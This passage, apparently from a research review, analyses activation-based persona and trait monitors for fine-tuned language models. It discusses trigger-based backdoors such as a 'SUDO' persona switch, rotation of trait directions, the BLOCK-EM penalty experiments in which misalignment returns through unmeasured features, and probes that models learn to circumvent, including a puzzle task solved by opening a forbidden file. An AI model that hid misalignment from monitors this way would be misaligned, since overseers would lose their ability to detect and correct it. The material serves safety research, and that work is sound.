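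This also affects how to interpret the seven-trait monitor's low error rates. Nghiem and colleagues counted all 12 runs on number sequences with sinister associations as safe because the models answered generic questions normally. But Dubiński and colleagues identify that dataset as an early example of conditional misalignment. If any of the 156 checkpoints from those runs would misbehave on prompts resembling the number sequences, the monitor missed them and Nghiem and colleagues counted the misses as correct. The 1.8 percent false negative rate covers only misalignment that generic questions reveal. Nghiem and colleagues say their results provide no guarantee against hidden backdoors.

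### Do trait readings depend on the cue too?

Dubiński and colleagues measured behaviour, not activations, so the claim that their models' trait readings would stay flat on neutral prompts is a tentative inference.

A constant change in activations can produce conditional behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose risky options when a prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. Adding a single vector at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present, could produce this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to work through attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. It changes which information reaches the last token, and this affects the choice only when the prompt contains the trigger. When the researchers restored the original pattern of attention from the last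 token, the trigger stopped working.

A monitor that read this layer at the last token would detect the same shift on every prompt, with or without the trigger. The trait readings would change if the vector overlapped with a trait direction, but there is no particular reason to expect this, since a vector that helps a model find a trigger need not resemble one for recklessness.

The second reason is that Kaplan's readings on Qwen3.5-9B moved even in contexts where step-by-step reasoning kept most of the change out of the model's answers. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to do this, and replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still seemed to have about half the effect. The readings are taken before the model writes any reasoning, so they can detect a change that the reasoning later overrides.

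Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They built what they call a persona switch, a model that takes on a malicious character only when it encounters a trigger. In 500 of the training examples, a trigger such as "SUDO" came before the user's question and the answer was malicious. In another 500, the same questions appeared without a trigger and the answers were harmless. They made similar models for sycophancy and for confidently inventing facts, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

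Another language model scored how strongly each answer expressed the trait. Without the trigger, the scores stayed near those of the original model for all three traits. With it, the score for the trained trait rose sharply while the others stayed low.

For the malicious Qwen model, the researchers also projected its activations while answering onto an "evil" persona vector. Without the trigger, both the projections and the behaviour scores stayed near baseline. With the trigger, both rose, and answers with larger projections tended to be more malicious. Projecting onto the persona vector was therefore enough to detect the change, but a monitor that used only prompts without the trigger would have missed it.

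When Su and colleagues combined the trigger with prompts written to suit the malicious character, the Qwen model gave usable harmful instructions 95 percent of the time. Without the trigger, it refused 97 percent of harmful requests. The projection onto the evil direction was high for successful attacks and near baseline for failed ones.

This evidence comes from one model, and Su and colleagues describe it as correlational. They averaged the activations over the model's answers, and malicious answers contain malicious words, so some of the rise in the projection may come from the words rather than from a change in character that preceded them. A reading at the last input token would separate the two better. They also planted the trigger deliberately and trained the model on the same questions without it, which teaches a model to treat the two cases differently. With an accidental cue, the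 model might distinguish the cases less sharply, and part of the change might show up on neutral prompts.

Even so, the experiment separates two ways a monitor can fail. A trait may be missing from the list, as self-preservation is from the seven-trait monitor, and the developer then needs to add a direction. Or the monitor may have the right direction but use the wrong prompts, and the developer then needs different prompts because adding directions won't help. The readings look equally flat in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from them which problem to fix.

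Researchers still commonly measure traits on neutral prompts. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports changes along eight persona vectors on neutral questions after training on false answers. The largest shifts were in dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, and these shifts were larger when the training data was more wrong. When the researchers ran the training data through the original model, the same three traits also rose as the data became more wrong.

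Readings on the training data are useful because the data contains whatever cues the model is about to learn. But they don't measure how the model will change, and averaging them over a large dataset dilutes the effect of a small harmful part, just as averaging over prompts does. Developers can also test the model on prompts that resemble its training data, but the inoculation experiments show that they may not recognise every cue.

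### Would monitoring live use solve the problem?

One reply is that users will supply the cues, so developers do not have to guess them. A monitor that measures activations during real conversations will do so whenever a cue comes up, and the persona-switch experiment suggests that the reading would rise.

Live readings can also track gradual changes. Beckmann and Butlin describe a conversation that Lu and colleagues had with Qwen 3 32B, in which the user kept asking the model to focus on its own experience. The model's activations moved steadily away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, and the model began to say it was conscious. When the researchers kept its activations from moving too far from the assistant end, this behaviour disappeared.

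Beckmann and Butlin then edited the stored information from the model's earlier answers in such a conversation, moving it towards the assistant end. When asked ten times who it was, the edited model called itself a language model every time, while the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine". A model's character in a conversation can therefore depend partly on its own earlier answers, and separate neutral prompts don't include those answers.

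However, live monitoring has to read the right tokens. In another small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin held the model near the assistant end of the axis only while it was writing. This kept the readings on its answers close to that end, but those on the user's messages were almost the same as in an unrestricted conversation. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user while it processes the user's words. Averaging the readings over those words would therefore reveal little about the model's current character. Readings on the answers work better, but they are available only after the model has begun to write.

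A disposition that the model rarely expresses may also remain hard to find. The model trained on fish recipes gave a misaligned answer to the fishing-trip question 8.7 percent of the time, or on average about once in every 11 or 12 answers. If the reading rises only when the answer is misaligned, as in the persona-switch experiment, most conversations that contain the cue would look normal. If it rises whenever the cue appears, a developer would find the problem much sooner. Dubiński and colleagues' results don't show which of these happens.

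Monitoring live conversations can also cause false alarms because, unlike a fixed set of prompts, their subjects keep changing, and some users legitimately ask for a villain's speech. Running the original model on the same text would cancel some of these differences but require roughly twice the computation. Even a 1 percent false alarm rate would still be a problem. If ten answers in a million were harmful and the monitor flagged all ten, it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

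Live monitoring also does not help people who download a model and run it themselves, unless they install their own monitor. Nor can it help a developer decide whether to release a checkpoint, because the conversations that contain the cue have not happened yet. Anthropic monitors transcripts earlier, during training, and can include agent tasks, but this covers only situations that arise in training.

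## Does a fixed direction keep representing its trait?

A direction that developers extract before fine-tuning usually stays related to its trait, but its reading may stop being a reliable measure of how the model behaves. The relationship between the reading and behaviour may be nonlinear. The trait may be too varied for one direction to represent. Training may also rotate the model's representation of the trait away from the original direction. Using prompts that contain the right cues solves none of these problems. The evidence for nonlinear relationships and for traits with several parts is fairly good, but there is much less evidence on how far fine-tuning rotates a trait's direction.

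### Curved links between readings and behaviour

Suppose that a model's rate of harmful answers depends on its reading x for a harmful trait as follows:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − x))

Moving the reading from 1 to 2 raises the rate from 1.8 to 4.7 percent, moving it from 4 to 5 raises the rate from 27 to 50 percent, and moving it from 8 to 9 raises the rate from 95 to 98 percent. The direction is exactly right in this example, but no straight line predicts the rate well from the reading. A random forest can fit this curved relationship, which may help explain why it made fewer errors than the linear rule on the seven-trait readings.

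One method for scoring a model's personality from its activations relies on a roughly linear relationship between those activations and how strongly the model shows a trait. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) prompt a model to show a trait and then its opposite, and a judge model scores both sets of answers from 0 to 100. They then measure how far the activations under a neutral prompt lie along the line from the opposite's activations to the trait's. If the answers score 10 for the opposite and 90 for the trait, and the neutral activations lie 40 percent of the way along the line, the model's score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42.

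Their theory rests on an assumption of local linearity. For a trait with direction d, a small shift δ in the activation h changes the trait score g by an amount proportional to the shift along d, plus an error:

g(h + δ) = g(h) + a(δ · d) + error, where |error| ≤ L|δ|²

Here a and L are positive constants, and the assumption covers only shifts shorter than some fixed radius. The error can grow with the square of the shift. If a = 1 and L = 0.05, a shift of 2 along d changes the score by 2, with an error of at most 0.2. A shift of 10 changes it by 10, with an error of up to 5. The theory includes no value for this radius in a real model, so a developer cannot use the theory to check whether a training run has stayed within it.

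Ma and colleagues assume that a fixed direction keeps representing its trait, but they do not test this directly. Their scores are stable when the prompts are reworded. For extraversion in Qwen 2.5 7B, the standard deviation was 2.5 points, compared with 15.3 when a judge scored open-ended answers directly. But a stable score can still be wrong. For neuroticism in Llama 3 8B, their method gave about 32 and direct scoring gave about 12. The relationship between position and score may be nonlinear between the two poles, or the neutral activations may lie off the line that joins them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when a trait's effects are nonlinear or depend strongly on context.

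The reading can also level off, as it did when Nghiem and colleagues used full fine-tuning. After that, the size of the measured drift no longer indicated how far a model had moved towards misalignment.

### When readings, words and choices disagree

A model's response to steering can be irregular. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, extracted directions for altruism and forgiveness from Qwen 2.5 7B and had the model play simple games about money. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to a partner who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered towards altruism at strength 3. Steering it away from altruism made it slightly more selfish at low strengths, but beyond strength −2 it began to offer more. This suggests that selfishness may not be simply the reverse of altruism in activation space.

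In a Trust Game, the model decides how much money to send to a partner who has betrayed it before. As the researchers steered it more strongly towards forgiveness, a judge rated its answers as more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. In another game, where the model had to make amends for a loss it had caused, steering towards altruism tripled its altruism ratings but raised the amount it offered by only 50 percent.

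These comparisons set ratings of the model's language against its choices, so they do not directly test trait readings. When Sun and Zhang used prompts instead of steering to make the model more altruistic, projections onto the altruism direction rose along with the ratings. But adding the forgiveness vector at a layer necessarily raises the projection there, so a monitor reading that layer during the Trust Game would have registered more forgiveness while the model acted less forgivingly.

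The evidence comes from one small model, and strong steering also made its answers less coherent, so fine-tuning might not produce such a sharp split. Still, calibrating a monitor on graded text fits it to how answers sound. If the model will spend money or run commands, the calibration data should include those actions.

### Interference between traits

Two traits can also affect each other's expression. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, audited 53 traits in two open models. In one of them, Qwen3-8B, they also steered along two trait vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits such as sarcasm, optimism and sycophancy. They compared each trait's score with its score when they steered for that trait alone.

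| Result of steering for both traits | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both traits stayed strong | 64 |
| One trait stayed strong and the other fell by more than 20 points | 67 |
| Both traits fell by more than 20 points | 40 |

In each of the 40 worst cases, the model showed little of either trait without steering. When it already showed at least one trait strongly, the two never collapsed together.

A rule that adds up each trait's separate effect could do badly on such combinations. However, some of the interference has a linear explanation, because two vectors that point in partly opposite directions partly cancel. Zeng and colleagues also applied both vectors at full strength and did not compare them with random vectors of the same length, so some pairs may have collapsed because the combined push was too large. A joint rule such as a random forest can account for interactions, but only those in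 its calibration runs.

### Can one direction represent a whole trait?

A model can have more than one direction that controls refusal. Refusal once looked like a clear case of a behaviour with a single direction, because researchers could switch it off by removing one. In *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), the researchers rebuilt the refusal direction of Gemma 2 2B from 64 sparse autoencoder features. The rebuilt direction had a cosine of only 0.51 with the original, an angle of about 59 degrees. Removing either direction from the activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 100 percent to about 10 percent.

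Removing either of two quite different directions can therefore change the same behaviour about equally. A monitor that tracks one of them would register movement along the other only about half as strongly. A successful steering test shows that a direction affects a trait, but not that it captures the whole trait.

A trait such as evil also has several forms. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the answers used to compute their "evil" vectors by four roots of evil from psychology: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a threatened ego, harm justified by ideals, and harm for pleasure. Harm from ego or idealism was rare in the answers, partly because of the researchers' prompts. A direction averaged over these answers mostly reflects the other two forms. If fine-tuning made a model harm people for an ideal, the reading might rise less than the behaviour warranted.

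The forms do seem to share something. The researchers extracted vectors from character descriptions, dialogue and stories. These methods brought out different sides of the trait, but each vector made the model more evil in all three formats, by 9.9 to 12.8 points on average, from a baseline of 1.6. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* also supports single directions, since it used one per trait and found a match with human judgements of traits. But a direction can contribute to such a match without capturing its whole trait, as long as it captures enough to place the trait correctly among the others.

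In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) present stronger evidence against straight lines. They gave three models about 2,000 personas, from pediatricians to characters in novels, and averaged each persona's activations over 40 questions. They estimated that the resulting points lie on a curved surface with 15 to 23 dimensions. If the surface matters for behaviour, distance along it should predict better than straight-line distance which personas behave alike.

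To test this, the researchers took sets of three personas and used each distance to predict which of two behaved more like the third. They used only easy cases, where one persona's behavior differed from the third's at least three times as much as the other's did. Guessing would be right half the time. Straight-line distance was right 61 to 62 percent of the time, and distance along the surface was right 66 to 68 percent of the time, which still left about a third of these easy cases wrong. About two points of the gain came from giving more weight to directions along which personas seldom differ, which has nothing to do with curvature. The gain was 11 to 12 points for the quarter of pairs where the surface bent most, but only 1 to 1.5 points where it was nearly flat.

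The researchers also steered each model from one persona to another in small steps. For the most strongly curved pairs, moving in a straight line shifted Big Five personality scores in the right direction on only 47 to 52 percent of steps. Following the surface raised this to between 63 and 69 percent. Some of the errors probably come from noise in scoring such small changes, but noise would affect both methods.

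This is evidence about the space of characters, not about any one trait. Even if that space is curved, a fixed direction can still measure a trait, just as a vertical line can measure height on a curved hillside. The results also fit the local-linearity assumption, since straight lines worked about as well as curved ones over the flatter parts of the surface. A fixed direction is more likely to mislead when training turns the model into a very different character than when it slightly changes the existing one.

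### Traits that resist extraction

Sometimes a developer cannot obtain a direction at all. The standard method used by Zeng and colleagues needs answers that show the trait, and a safety-trained model may refuse to write them. They sorted traits into three groups using scores from 0 to 100:

- *natural*, if the model scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds at most 10 points
- *steerable*, if it scores below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points
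- *intractable*, if it scores below 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points, or if the method gives no usable direction

Only one trait was intractable in Qwen3-8B, compared with five in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The researchers also could not extract a direction for evil in gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused whenever the word "evil" appeared in its system prompt and so produced no evil answers to average.

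The researchers recovered a direction from a publicly available version of gpt-oss-20b that someone had fine-tuned to put completing a task ahead of honesty and consent. This version did write evil answers. Adding the direction to the original model raised its average evil score to as much as 61.6, though scores varied widely between answers. In some cases the original model identified in its step-by-step reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content, and refused.

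A developer could therefore build a missing direction from a less restricted relative of the model. But without a comparison with random vectors, the experiment does not show how much of the effect is specific to evil. It also shows only that the vector can change behaviour, not that it would detect gradual change during fine-tuning.

The seven-trait monitor reads activations just before the model starts to answer, so the text of a refusal can't affect them. But if the model is about to refuse the prompts at one pole, the direction may still partly represent refusal instead of the trait.

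Both models already showed all nine traits for work as an agent, including being ethical and collaborative, so steering could not raise their scores much. A monitor would need to detect a decline in these traits, but Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer against them, so their results do not show whether the directions would detect one.

### How rotation weakens a reading

Even a direction that fits a trait perfectly at first can become less accurate if training changes how the model represents the trait. Let d be the original direction and d′ the direction after training, both of length one, with an angle θ between them. Then

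d′ = cos θ · d + sin θ · u

where u is a direction perpendicular to d. If the activation moves by m along d′, the old reading changes by

m(d′ · d) = m cos θ

If the direction that represents a trait turns by 20 degrees, measuring along the old direction misses only 6 percent of a change in the trait. It misses half of the change after a turn of 60 degrees and all of it after a turn of 90 degrees.

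In the invented model from the first section, the harmlessness direction was (0.6, −0.8, 0). Suppose training turns it by 60 degrees, to about (0.3, −0.4, 0.87), and the model then becomes less harmless by 2.4 units along the new direction. The average activation changes by about (−0.72, 0.96, −2.08). Measured along the old direction, the change is 0.6 × (−0.72) − 0.8 × 0.96 = −1.2, or half the real change.

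The sycophancy reading also falls, by about 1.1. Dividing the changes by the original activation length of 6 gives a drift vector of (−0.2, −0.18). From this, the linear rule predicts that 3.2 percent of answers will be misaligned, which is below the alarm line of 6 percent. Without the rotation, the same loss of harmlessness would have given a prediction of 10.9 percent and set off the alarm.

Rotation can also change a reading when the trait has not changed. If the trait's direction turns but the activations' component along it stays the same, the reading along the original direction shrinks even though the model behaves as before.

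Calibration can compensate for some rotation. If every run rotates a direction by about the same angle, calibration fits the rule to the weaker readings. The rule may fail on a new run that rotates the direction further than the calibration runs did.

A trait's direction can still represent the trait even if a related feature has a low cosine with it. *Delta-Crosscoder (2026)* examines a Qwen 2.5 7B model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, using a dictionary of features designed to reveal differences between two models. The feature most responsible for the misalignment had a cosine of about 0.17 with persona directions for toxicity and refusal. This is roughly ten times what we would expect from a random direction, but a measurement along either persona direction would still capture only about 17 percent of a movement along the feature. The feature may represent something broader than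 either persona, in which case the old directions could still fit their traits.

### Does training rotate trait directions?

The clearest measurements of how trait directions rotate come from pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted four trait directions at checkpoints throughout the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. Usable directions first appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. Their cosine similarity with the final directions was about 0.3, which is an angle of about 73 degrees. Most of the rotation happened early, and neighbouring checkpoints had similar directions throughout.

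An old direction can remain useful for steering after such a large turn. The earliest vectors still strengthened their traits in the fully trained chat model, though later vectors generally worked better. This is consistent with the low cosine, because a large push along the old direction includes a substantial push along the new one. In a second model, Apertus 8B, however, "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version. Monitoring is also less reliable with an old direction. A monitor that used the earliest direction at the end of pretraining would register only about 30 percent of a movement along the final direction.

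*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training (2024)* reported that feature directions keep moving after their meaning has formed and settle only late in training. Fine-tuning starts from directions that have mostly settled and is much shorter than pretraining, so we should expect it to rotate them less than pretraining does. But a developer cannot predict from these findings how far a particular fine-tuning run will rotate them.

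The kind of change matters as well as its size. If fine-tuning adds the same vector b to every activation, the difference that defines a trait direction stays exactly the same:

(h⁺ + b) − (h⁻ + b) = h⁺ − h⁻

The direction can therefore rotate only if the shift varies with the input, as in conditional misalignment. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It (2026)* reports that supervised fine-tuning rearranged a model's representations of people, places and other entities relative to one another instead of moving them all together. Those experiments concerned factual knowledge, but they show that the shift is not always constant.

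Galichin and colleagues studied the much larger step from a base model to its chat version. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and used them to reconstruct the activations of the chat models. Reconstruction became only about 7 to 8 percent worse, which suggests that chat training mostly reused existing features. However, chat training changed which tokens activated those features. Among tokens where the two models' activations differed most, only 10 to 50 percent of the features active in either model were active in both.

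Refusal is an example. Of the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful instructions in Gemma 2 2B before chat training, the researchers found only five among the top 64 afterwards. A direction found by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts could therefore change considerably even if every feature kept its meaning. The researchers did not measure the angle between the directions before and after training, and some of the mismatch may come from the different prompt formats they had to use for the two models.

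Other results seem more reassuring. *Personality Vector (2025)* compares a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned to have a certain personality with an ordinary one prompted to have it, and finds that their activations have a cosine similarity above 0.90 at every layer. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning (2026)* also reports that activations stay highly aligned after substantial fine-tuning, even though individual sparse autoencoder features change.

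A model's activations can stay similar during training while its trait directions change. Two activations with a cosine of 0.90 can still differ by a perpendicular component almost half as long as either activation. A trait direction depends on differences between activations, and these differences can change a lot while the large part the activations share stays the same. The success of the seven-trait monitor is better evidence that fixed directions remain useful during short LoRA runs, but it doesn't measure how far the model's trait directions turn. A developer could measure this by extracting each direction with the same prompts before and after a run and computing the cosine between the two versions.

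### Re-extracting directions at each checkpoint

One remedy is to extract the directions again at every checkpoint, so that they follow any rotation. With the method of Nghiem and colleagues, this would take 300 activations for each of seven traits, or 2,100 passes through the model, compared with 115 for an ordinary reading. The method requires no generated answers or grading.

The main difficulty is that the measuring scale changes too. If d(0) is the original direction and d(k) the one extracted at checkpoint k, the change in the reading is

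h(k) · d(k) − h(0) · d(0) = [h(k) − h(0)] · d(0) + h(k) · [d(k) − d(0)]

The first term is the ordinary drift. The second comes from the change of direction, and it can be large because whole activations are long compared with the changes training makes to them. In the invented model, the average activation was (4, 2, 4) and the harmlessness reading was 0.8. If the direction turns as before but the average activation stays the same, the reading rises to about 3.9. The model would appear to have become much more harmless only because the direction changed.

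A developer can avoid this false jump by projecting both models' activations onto the new direction:

[h(k) − h(0)] · d(k)

In the rotated example, this gives the full change of −2.4. But readings from different checkpoints are now taken along different directions, so the developer cannot simply join them into one curve. An alarm rule calibrated on the old directions may not suit the new ones, and the new direction may not have represented harmlessness in the original model.

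A developer could also measure where the model's neutral activations lie between the trait's two poles at each checkpoint, as Ma and colleagues do for a single model. This avoids the false jump too, but the poles can move. Suppose the original model scores 5 for evil when prompted to be kind and 85 when prompted to be evil, and its neutral activations lie 10 percent of the way from the kind pole to the evil pole. Its estimated score is 13. If fine-tuning raises the scores at the poles to 30 and 90, the same position gives an estimated score of 36. The position alone would show no change, so the developer would have to grade new answers at both poles.

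The trait that a label refers to may also change. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that, during OLMo 3's pretraining, cruelty for pleasure became more common in the answers used to extract the evil direction, and the sycophantic answers less often avoided a problem by being indirect. A direction re-extracted from these later answers fits the current model better but may measure a somewhat different trait from the one the developer first chose.

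It seems more sensible to keep the original directions for the alarm and occasionally extract new ones as a check. The developer should use the same prompts each time, because rewording them also turns the directions. Repeating the extraction with different subsets of the questions would show how much of a measured turn is sampling noise. If a direction has turned by clearly more than the noise, the developer should test the model's behaviour and recalibrate the monitor.

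*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning? (2026)* passes the activations from every checkpoint through the same sparse autoencoder and tracks how the average activity of each feature changes. This keeps the measurements comparable over time. But a feature may respond to different text after training, just as a trait direction can stop representing its trait, so researchers also need to check which tokens activate the feature at later checkpoints.

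## What happens when training works against the measured directions?

If a developer trains a model to keep certain readings low, the unwanted behaviour can develop through parts of the activations that nobody measures, while the readings still look safe. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) almost eliminated emergent misalignment in short training runs by penalising 20 internal features, but it came back in longer runs. A monitor that only observes training does not create this problem.

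### Observing and optimising

The seven-trait monitor only observes. Nghiem and colleagues took their readings from saved checkpoints, so the models would have turned out the same if nobody had measured them. But a developer can also make a reading part of what training tries to minimise:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The task loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The penalty grows as the readings move in an unwanted direction, and λ sets its strength. The developer is only observing if λ is zero. A positive λ makes training favour changes that improve the model's predictions without moving the readings.

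Suppose the invented model from earlier sections predicts the training answers best once its unlisted trait, permissiveness, has risen by 3. Without a penalty, the shortest change that achieves this is (0, 3, 0). It lowers the harmlessness reading by 2.4, raises the sycophancy reading by 1.8 and sets off the alarm.

A strong penalty on both readings favours the change (4, 3, −2.25) instead. Permissiveness still rises by 3, but the harmlessness reading changes by 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, and the sycophancy reading by 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2.25 = 0, so the penalty is zero and the alarm does not go off. This change is almost twice as long as the first one (5.5 units against 3), so it would probably take more training to reach.

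This effect can occur without the model knowing about the monitor or intending to hide anything, because training makes whatever changes still lower the loss. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call it "circumvention" rather than the more common "obfuscation", which suggests an intent to conceal.

A penalty that keeps the readings low will prevent the behaviour if the model can only produce it by moving along the measured directions. Experiments are needed to find out how often real models can produce it in other ways.

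### How BLOCK-EM chooses its features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu, at Carnegie Mellon University, worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. They used an existing sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, trained on activations at layer 20 of the model's 32 layers. First they fine-tuned a copy of the model on incorrect financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned. They then chose latents in three steps:

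1. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts and compared the average activity of every latent. They kept the 250 that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. They steered with each of these latents. They pushed the original model in the direction associated with misalignment to see whether it began to misbehave, and pushed the misaligned model the other way to see whether it improved. They kept up to 40 latents from each group.
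3. They varied the steering strength for each remaining latent and found the strongest push that left at most 10 percent of answers incoherent. They kept the 20 latents that worked best under this limit.

The steering tests were important. A penalty on 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, and a penalty on the 20 latents that had changed most, chosen without steering, reduced it only partly. Many features evidently change during harmful fine-tuning but contribute little to the harmful behaviour.

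Ustaomeroglu and Qu then fine-tuned the original model again, this time with a penalty. For a latent that had risen in the misaligned copy, the penalty at each token of a training answer is

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the latent's activity in the model being trained and z₀ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model reading the same text. If z₀ is 0.2, a rise to 0.5 costs 0.09, while a fall to 0.1 costs nothing. For a latent that had fallen in the misaligned copy, the penalty applies to falls instead of rises. The total is the sum over the 20 latents, averaged over the tokens of the training answers.

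### What the penalty achieved

The training data teaches the model to give incorrect financial advice. The penalty is meant to allow this while preventing bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. To measure the spread, Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the model on 29 prompts that they had not used to choose the latents, and had two other language models grade the answers.

The original model gave no misaligned answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, 40 percent of answers were misaligned. A penalty with λ = 1,000 cut this to 21 percent with hardly any incoherent answers. The strongest setting, λ = 100,000, cut it to 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of answers were incoherent. The graders do not count incoherent answers as misaligned, so the lower rate might partly reflect garbled text. But this cannot explain most of the improvement, because the rate would have been about 15 percent even if every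 incoherent answer would otherwise have been misaligned.

The same 20 latents also worked, without a new search, when the researchers trained models on six other kinds of bad answer, including incorrect health advice, incorrect legal advice and insecure code. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93 percent on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and success on the narrow training task fell by about 4 percent in relative terms. This was a better trade-off than inoculation prompting or a KL penalty gave.

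This result is encouraging for monitoring as well as prevention, because features found in one subject were involved in harmful changes in six others. The behaviour also seems to depend on a group of features rather than on a single one. Misalignment fell as the researchers penalised more of the 20 latents, with a sharp drop at around 13, but penalising only the three latents whose addition had brought about that drop had little effect.

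### Misalignment returns

All these results come from one epoch, meaning one pass through 5,900 training examples. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs with the penalty still in place, misalignment gradually returned, even when the penalty was strong. After two epochs at λ = 3,000, about 32 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 21 percent after one epoch with a weaker penalty in the earlier experiments. The longer runs used a different schedule for the learning rate (the size of each training step), so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

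The penalised latents apparently did not return to their harmful levels. The penalty stayed near zero throughout the longer runs, so these latents barely moved in the harmful direction on the training answers. A developer who monitored only those readings would have seen little sign of a problem.

However, the penalty covers only the training answers, while the researchers measured misalignment on other prompts and do not report how active the latents were on them. The experiments on conditional misalignment suggest that a reading can stay low on one kind of text and rise on another. The near-zero penalty therefore shows that training satisfied the constraint, but the latents may still have been active when the model misbehaved.

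### Why did it return?

Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations, more than one of which could be true: the latents may have changed their meaning, later layers may have bypassed the penalty, or the 20 latents may not have covered every direction at layer 20 that can cause misalignment.

If the latents had changed meaning, which is called feature drift, they would stay low but no longer control the behaviour. This would resemble the rotation of a trait direction. The researchers think feature drift is unlikely to be the main cause because, after misalignment had returned, the sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the model's layer-20 activations well. This evidence is indirect, because Galichin and colleagues found that reconstruction can stay fairly good even when many features respond to different tokens.

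A penalty at layer 20 directly constrains only the layers up to that point, so layers 21 to 32 could learn to produce harmful answers from activations that satisfy the penalty. To test this, the researchers froze those later layers and repeated the longer training. In single-epoch runs, freezing them had cut misalignment from 38 to 3 percent with almost no extra incoherence. Over more epochs, misalignment returned anyway, so it does not require changes to the later layers.

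The researchers favour the explanation that the penalised set is incomplete, so the earlier layers learn to carry the harmful signal in directions outside it, much as a residual change lies outside the span of a trait set.

The researchers used activation patching, which means copying activations from one model into another while both process the same text. They took the model that had become misaligned again and, at every token it wrote, replaced its layer-20 activation with the original model's. Misalignment fell from about 32 percent to zero, with no incoherent answers and only 2 percent refusals. The later layers kept any changes from fine-tuning, so those changes were not enough to cause misalignment on their own.

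In a second patching experiment, the researchers replaced only the activations for the prompt, one layer at a time. This reduced misalignment more at earlier layers than at later ones. They treat this result as weaker evidence because the experiment did not change the activations for the model's own answer.

Patching replaces a whole activation, so it shows where the signal is but not which directions carry it. The result is strong evidence against a bypass in later layers, but it does not distinguish incomplete coverage from feature drift, in which the old latents change their meaning.

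Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search for directions on the newly misaligned model and found another set of 20 latents at layer 20 that could induce and reduce misalignment. These latents had an average effect of 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the first set. The effect is the misalignment that steering induced in the original model plus the misalignment it removed from the misaligned one. Some of the difference may arise because the newly misaligned model had less misalignment to remove.

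The researchers then penalised a larger set of 100 latents, which combined latents from both searches. Misalignment was consistently lower over the longer runs than with the original 20, as expected if the original 20 did not cover everything relevant. But the researchers' other experiments suggest that the number of latents matters more than which models they came from. The improvement therefore suggests that 20 latents were too few, without proving that the behaviour had moved to the newly found ones.

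Penalising many more features tended to make the models worse at the task they were trained on, and combining a large set of features with a strong penalty could destabilise training.

### How far does this apply to trait monitors?

Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the features for BLOCK-EM by testing which ones caused the behaviour of a copy of the model that was already misaligned. A developer building an ordinary trait monitor lists traits such as honesty and power-seeking in advance, without this information. If training can get around 20 features chosen this carefully, it could probably get around a penalty on seven named traits at least as easily, though the experiment does not test this.

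The larger difference is that BLOCK-EM penalises its features, while a monitor only measures them. The return of misalignment therefore does not show that harmful fine-tuning normally avoids the measured directions. Long training does not by itself defeat a monitor either, since the alarm that Nghiem and colleagues recalibrated for long runs still flagged the dangerous checkpoints.

### Can the same monitor still be used afterwards?

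Other experiments have tested whether a reading remains useful once it becomes a training target. They use probes, small classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is a direction with a threshold, so it closely resembles a trait direction with an alarm.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) starts with two models that comply with harmful requests and trains them to lower a probe's estimate of harmfulness. When the researchers kept the probe fixed, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. They call this a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target.

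When the researchers kept updating the probe to fit the model's current activations, harmfulness fell much further, but the answers were not always good. One model responded to a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and others often produced garbled text. New linear probes fitted to the trained models distinguished harmful from harmless answers with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, about the same as on the original models. The researchers argue from this that developers need not rule out training on internal readings.

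A new probe may still work after the old one fails, so Fel and colleagues tested both. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle that it could solve honestly or by opening a forbidden file. In another, they trained two models to give fewer harmful answers. The table shows the results when training could adjust the activations directly to lower the probe's score.

| Property and length of training | Measure | Original probe before training | Original probe afterwards | Newly fitted probe afterwards |
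|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file, 150 updates | balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
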